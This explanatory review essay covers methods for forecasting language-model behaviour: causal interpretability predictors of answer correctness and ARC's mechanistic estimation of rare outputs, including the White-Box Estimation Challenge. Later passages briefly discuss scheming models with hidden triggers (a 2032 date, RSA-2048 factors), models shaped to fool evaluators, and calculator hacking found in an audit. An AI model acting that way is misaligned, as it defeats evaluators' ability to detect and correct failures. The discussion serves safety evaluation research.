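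In one task, the model reads that Ana and Ben were working at a café and that Ben decided to give a book to someone. It has to output the name that appears only once, which is Ana. Part of the model's internal activity represents whether the answer is the first or the second name. Researchers can confirm this by copying that activity into the model as it reads another sentence and checking whether the answer changes as expected.

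*Counterfactual simulation*, the first of the paper's two methods, uses the same operation to make a prediction:

1. Give the model the new sentence and record the activity that should represent "first" or "second".
2. Copy this activity into the model while it processes other sentences that it has already answered correctly.
3. Check whether it now picks the first or second name in those sentences, to match its answer to the new one.
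4. Use the success rate as a score for how likely the new answer is to be correct.

If copying the activity from Ana's sentence makes the model pick the first name in the other sentences, the model probably used its normal mechanism to answer "Ana". If the copied activity has no consistent effect, the model probably reached the answer in some other way, and the answer is less reliable.

The second method, *value probing*, requires fewer resources. The researchers train a simple classifier to predict "first" or "second" from the same activity and use its confidence as the score.

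Both methods require running the model on the new input, and counterfactual simulation also requires the model's answer. They therefore predict whether an answer is correct, not what it will be, and can't replace an assessor that predicts success before the model runs. They could still help a user decide which answers to check.

Huang and colleagues used five tasks and changed each in two ways. Their baselines were the model's confidence in its own output and classifiers trained on its internal activity without regard to what that activity causes. The table shows the AUROC for one of the two changes to each task.

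| Task | Change | Best baseline | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the name that appears once | Chinese names | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Say whether a price is within a range | A different currency | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Name a city's country | Both worked examples from Suriname | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | An extra option claiming that A is correct | 0.77 | 0.81 |
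| Obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter | Longer passages | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over the earlier methods. Value probing was usually worse. On familiar inputs, the causal methods had little or no advantage. For the price task, an ordinary classifier that read the activity at the end of the prompt scored 0.96 on familiar inputs, compared with 0.91 for counterfactual simulation. When the currency changed, the classifier's score fell to 0.63, while counterfactual simulation's fell only to 0.86.

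### Whether a good predictor has to be a cause

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. Li and colleagues found features that predicted a behaviour, but removing them left the behaviour unchanged or strengthened it. The results are compatible because the two groups made different comparisons.

Li and colleagues compared many networks to find out which rule each had learned. A head that develops as a by-product of learning the nesting rule can show which networks learned it, regardless of what the head does. Huang and colleagues compared many inputs to one model and asked when its usual mechanism would still work. Many features may accompany correct answers on familiar inputs by coincidence, and they can stop doing so when the input uses a new currency. A feature that the answer depends on is more likely to keep accompanying correct answers.

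A causal role doesn't guarantee that a feature predicts correctness, either. Huang and colleagues found features in early layers that strongly controlled the output but predicted correctness poorly. They think the model computes these features easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. A causal role is therefore a good reason to try a feature as a predictor, but the feature still has to be tested on unfamiliar inputs that weren't used to choose it.

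Evidence from a model's internals can be ambiguous in the same way as its behaviour. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model in whose training data every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word could represent "doctor" or "man". Researchers can tell which only by trying an input that separates the two, such as a sentence about a woman who is a doctor. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behaviour. They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards.

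### Tests on larger models in 2026

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried Huang and colleagues' methods on two larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then judged whether they were correct. The judgements were only moderately accurate, so the researchers tried to predict which ones to trust. They trained the predictors on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on programs in another. The table gives the average AUROC.

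| Method | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Value probing | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

For Qwen, the result resembles Huang and colleagues' finding, since the causal methods lost less accuracy than the ordinary classifier in a new language. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative. The methods did worse under a bigger change. Qwen predictors trained on programming puzzles and tested on practical tasks all had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

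The successful predictions were also fairly coarse, coming mainly from recognising problems on which Qwen's judgement was unreliable. When the predictors had to distinguish Qwen's correct judgements from its incorrect ones about programs for the same problem, their AUROC in a new language was only about 0.62.

Campos and colleagues also found that, in some layers of gpt-oss, copying a small part of the model's activity from one input to another produced the intended yes-or-no judgement more than 90% of the time. Although this part of the activity could control the judgement, it predicted whether the judgement was right no better than a randomly chosen part did.

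*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on the problem that Li and colleagues studied with brackets. Contestants are given an olympiad mathematics problem that a model has solved, and must predict whether the model will still succeed when the organisers change details such as the lengths of a triangle's sides. Such changes can cause even frontier models, including GPT-5.2, to fail. In a preliminary trial on an 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier based on the model's internal activity was right 58% of the time and one based on signs of its confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures varied considerably between parts of the small sample, so the first may not be a real improvement on guessing.

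An internal classifier can also look impressive because it is compared with a weak baseline. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that answered "yes" to every question and so was right exactly half the time. Correcting a single threshold, at which the model switched from "no" to "yes", raised its accuracy to 81%. Before that correction, its internal activity seemed to contain knowledge that was missing from its answers. Huang and colleagues' comparison avoids this particular problem because changing the threshold doesn't affect AUROC.

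A model's weights may help forecast its behavior even when nobody can explain what they do. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a copy of a model to read one of the model's chains of thought and predict how often the model would repeat its answer, or how the answer would change if part of the question were removed. The trained copies were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text, and copies whose weights were scrambled before training did worse. But the models had only 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, the trained copies usually needed some retraining for a new kind of question, and the method, like persona vectors, needs access to the model itself.

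Scale is also a practical obstacle. Huang and colleagues did not run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model because it would have taken too much computing. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers had applied trained "lenses", which translate internal activity into words, only to models with at most 20 billion parameters. The paper's version needs fewer computing resources and should work on larger models. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues also found that the components where a behaviour is easiest to see need not be the ones where an intervention changes it most, which fits what Li and colleagues saw in much smaller networks.

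A greater obstacle for novel outputs is that evaluators must already know which mechanism to look for. Li and colleagues knew both bracket rules in advance, and Huang and colleagues took their mechanisms from earlier research. For the exam questions, Huang and colleagues knew how the model selected one of several options but not how it worked out the law or algebra. On familiar questions, the model's own confidence predicted its success slightly better than counterfactual simulation did. Nobody has even this partial an account of how a frontier model finds a new proof, so evaluators can't yet check whether the model still uses the mechanism behind its earlier proofs when it tries the next theorem.

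## Estimating outputs from a network's weights

Evaluators might not need to understand a model's mechanism if an algorithm could turn it into a forecast. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, is trying to build such algorithms. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes explanations of a network, written in a formal language, that could be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to read. Attention patterns have given clues about which rule a network had learned, but ARC wants enough information to calculate how often the network will produce a certain kind of output, with less computation than running it many times.

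### Why samples say little about rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low probability estimation. It starts with a model M, a distribution D of inputs, and a property C that equals 1 if an output has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The goal is to estimate

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x is a random input from D

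The obvious way to estimate p, the probability that an input produces a given kind of output, is to run the model on n inputs and count how many do. The chance that none do is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). With 10,000 inputs, that chance is 99% if p is one in a million and almost 100% if p is one in a trillion, so a count of zero can't distinguish between the two. It only gives 95% confidence that p is below about 3 in 10,000.

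Counting how often an output occurs in n samples estimates its probability p with a typical error of about 1/√(np), as a fraction of p. This error reaches 100% when p is 1/n. For smaller probabilities, guessing zero has a lower squared error than counting.

Such small probabilities can matter because a failure that is rare in testing may become common under distribution shift. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Extreme value forecasts can also estimate probabilities below 1/n, but they could miss a trigger like this.

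### Experiments on small language models

Wu and Hilton tested several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The property was that the model's top prediction for the next token (a word or piece of a word) was a particular target token. The inputs were eight kinds of random text, such as English words in no sensible order.

To estimate the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then picked up to 256 targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The rarest had appeared only about four times, so even these estimates were rough. Each method could use about 65,000 runs, too few for simple counting to work.

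Two of the methods use importance sampling. Both search for inputs that make the target more likely, whereas Angell and colleagues later altered the model. One method adjusts each position in the text separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find combinations of tokens that jointly make the target more likely.

The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding an input that produces the target. The simpler one measures how far the target's score falls below the highest score, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and estimates how often the gap would close. The other splits the model's activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts. It assumes the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns the 65,000 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial cases. It then calculates how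 many of these would produce the target.

The researchers scored an estimate q of a true probability p as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Splitting and recombining activity | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
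| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but its score on the largest model was 1.48, the same score that an estimate about 11 times too high would get. The scores also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because the researchers adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other targets, which a real evaluator would not have.

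With many more runs, the splitting method stopped improving and still did worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton blame its assumption that the two parts are independent. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argues in *Low Probability Estimation* that their paper is ultimately a negative result for ARC's methods.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling can fail when the right inputs are too hard to find. Their example is a model that applies the SHA-256 hash function to its input and outputs the result, a scrambled 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but anyone can easily estimate that hash's probability as about 1 in 2^256 by treating the function as random.

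### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around a conjecture that it calls the matching sampling principle. For every type of network, the conjecture says, there is an estimator that can do at least as well as sampling if it receives the network's weights and a suitable explanation of their structure. The explanation can't be much longer than the weights. For any tolerance ε, the estimator must meet three conditions:

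1. It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the error expected from averaging 1/ε² samples.
3. It is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure.

An explanation could meet the requirement as stated by simply containing the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, the context, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over random contexts. A more practical version also requires that an algorithm can find the explanation by following the network's training, in about the time the training takes.

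The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer explains it as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. In his example, each number up to 2^30 gets +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average of these values.

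Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 520 with +1 and 480 with −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator could start by assuming that the two values are equally common and that each number's value is independent of the others. It would then add up the 1,000 known values and estimate that the rest sum to zero, giving 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. This is much closer to the real average, which is very near zero. Winer notes that the independence assumption would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, though strictly the hypothesis implies only that the total grows about as slowly as it would for coin tosses.

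This is an example of a heuristic estimator, which calculates a best guess from plausible but unproved assumptions, often including independence. If someone points out a structure that makes an assumption false, the estimator's guess should change.

ARC gives two main reasons to expect the principle to hold. The first is that knowing the structure can save a huge amount of work. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it has three properties, and the estimator has grounds to treat them as independent. If each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of all three together is 10^−18. Estimating each probability separately takes about 3 million samples in total, while observing all three properties together takes about 10^18.

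The second reason is that if the true value differs from the heuristic guess by too much to be chance, the difference should have an explanation. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits will output 1 half the time, but the circuit does so 49% of the time. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. The explanation could be that parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which makes their results correlated. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and by luck 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. The explanation could then identify those ten bits, and the estimator could check all 1,024 combinations.

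The second argument works only if every such departure has an explanation short enough to use. That is plausible for circuits like these, but nobody has proved it in general. The principle is also hard to refute, because ARC can attribute an estimator's failure to an incomplete explanation. If the principle were true of all networks, an evaluator could even estimate how often one chess program will beat another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without playing a game or using Elo ratings.

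### Carrying statistics through a random network

Networks with random weights are a natural place to start because they have no learned structure to explain. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function. The function was usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The task was to estimate a particular network's average output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve.

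The method, cumulant propagation, tracks statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders describe departures from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the known cumulants of the inputs.
2. Calculate how a layer's weights change them. This step needs no further approximation.
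3. Estimate how ReLU changes them, by treating each neuron's input as a bell curve with small corrections.
4. Repeat for each layer and report the means at the end.

### A one-layer example

Suppose a network has two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its two hidden neurons receive 3x₁ + 4x₂ and 5x₁ − 12x₂. The first sum has variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The second has a standard deviation of 13 by the same calculation.

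A bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ has a mean of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, after ReLU. The neurons' means are therefore 1.99 and 5.19. If the output is twice the first neuron minus the second, its mean is 3.99 − 5.19 = −1.20. This calculation is exact and doesn't require running the network. Sampling would need about 1.2 million runs to get a typical error of 0.01.

The probability of a rare event is just as easy to calculate here. The first neuron exceeds 25 only when its input is more than five standard deviations above average, which happens about once in 3.5 million inputs. An evaluator would need about that many runs to expect to see it once.

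A second layer makes the problem harder. The output has a mean of −1.20 and a standard deviation of 10.92, but its distribution is no longer a bell curve. If it goes through another ReLU, treating it as a bell curve gives an average of 3.78, when the correct value is 3.40. Tracking higher cumulants can reduce this error. Widening the network can too, because a sum of hundreds of neurons' outputs is usually closer to a bell curve than a sum of two.

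### Comparison with sampling at equal computation

Wu and colleagues show that if each layer has width n and cumulants are tracked up to order K, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K. Doubling the width therefore cuts the error by a factor of eight if K is 3. At a fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε², while their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε is small enough. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, but experiments with ReLU gave the predicted pattern.

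For networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithms beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the factor was about 10 to 100. With eight, they did worse than sampling when K was 4. These comparisons measure computation in arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms often did worse than sampling, which Wu and colleagues attribute mainly to unoptimised code.

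They also tested rare outputs by replacing the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. The algorithm used about as much computation as N = 5,695 samples. For some probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, or about 2 in a million, its relative error was under 30%. Simple sampling would have had an error of about 1,000% there, and guessing zero has an error of 100%. The algorithm was more accurate than the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

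One of those alternatives used samples to estimate the first three orders of cumulants just before the final step, then extrapolated. It did worse than calculating the cumulants from the weights. This result is better for ARC's approach than the 2024 experiments were, but it comes from a much simpler kind of network.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd then invited others to improve on these methods. Entrants wrote programs that took a random network's weights and estimated the average activity of its final neurons within a fixed limit on computation. The programs could use sampling, but ARC said in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid black-box sampling entirely.

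Among the published methods from the first phase, however, improved forms of sampling beat methods based on cumulants, according to *A technique census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026). The networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. ARC's third-order method gained a factor of 46 at four layers but only 1.3 at 32 layers, where it was also unstable. The fourth-order method ran out of memory. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes starting with an analytic estimator that lost to simple sampling, then switching to an improved sampler that scored 23 times better.

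Some entrants found that calculations from the weights were more useful as an aid to sampling. If the calculated average at a middle layer differs from the average in the samples, the program can use the difference to correct its final estimate for unrepresentative samples. One team cut its error by a factor of 2.39 this way. The correction depends on the accuracy of the calculated average, which declines in deeper layers.

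The census doesn't show which approach was best, because few of the strongest entrants published their methods. One entrant found 864 submissions that scored better than their own, and nearly all were undocumented. The leaders' squared errors were roughly 100 times smaller than those of the best published method. But an entry with errors that small may be partly matching random errors in the organisers' reference answers. AIcrowd's rules therefore base the final ranking on new networks.

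The second phase closed on 17 October. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* puts the new networks at 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, which should suit ARC's methods better. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the methods' error grows with the ratio of depth to width, raised to the power K. If so, the second-order method's squared error would be about 64 times smaller than in the first phase. The budget would still allow roughly the same number of samples.

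The matching sampling principle is only that a good mechanistic estimator exists, so it would not be refuted if sampling outperformed a particular mechanistic method. But deep random networks are a fairly clean test of the principle, because they have no learned structure that could explain a failure. Wu and colleagues say they don't know whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as depth increases.

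### Extending the method to trained networks

Evaluators need forecasts for trained networks, where this method has no comparable guarantee. Training can make some higher-order cumulants much more important, and the algorithm would discard them. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to copy a random one, but ordinary training worked slightly better.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* replies with an analogy to proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the explanation after each training step and identifies the new structure the estimator must track. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder than the base case. Winer admits that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example,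 and says that continued failure to find one would be a "huge red flag".

Another problem is that a model's weights may contain no information about how often properties of real inputs occur together. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once, and supposes that each property occurs in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about 8 prompts per trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher.

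Winer answers that evaluators can learn about the inputs from samples, as long as they analyse the model mechanistically. He argues that training might have shaped the model to fool its evaluators, but nothing has shaped nature that way. This seems reasonable when the inputs are people's homework questions. The argument is weaker when the inputs come from other AI systems, because training has shaped those inputs too. Such inputs are increasingly common as agents exchange messages or read text that models wrote.

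A scheming model could also wait for a trigger that no realistic test distribution would include. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number too large to factor today. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of catastrophe on random prompts would be too small to cause alarm. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this problem but has no proposed solution.

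Matolcsi also doubts that anyone could estimate how often a chatbot, given ten random words, would end a reply of at least 100 words with a death threat, because a story could reach that ending in so many ways. ARC usually responds that an estimator only needs to know the probability as well as the model does. Matolcsi worked at ARC for over a year and still can't explain what that means, except when a model is explicitly thinking about the probability. He argues that the task is then to find out what the model believes, and that tracking distributions through its layers doesn't help.

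### Someone has to define the property

Even an estimator that worked on trained networks would need a property C to estimate, though the property can be fairly broad. Wu and Hilton suggest that "writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. The result would then be an estimate of how often GPT-4 says yes, including when it is wrong. ARC recognises that a model smarter than its detector could learn to fool it. Winer says the most neglected part of the group's plan is the question of what to align a model to.

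The method therefore forecasts rates without predicting the content of any output. If C were a proof checker and D a distribution of unproved theorems, a successful estimator could forecast how often a model would prove a theorem from D without running the model, but it wouldn't supply the proofs. It also wouldn't reveal misbehaviour that nobody had thought to include in C, whereas OpenAI's audit of replayed conversations found calculator hacking without anyone having specified it in advance.

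ARC's idea for catching unnamed failures is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good but comes from an unusual mechanism. Winer says nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture, and he says he can't explain how it would work.
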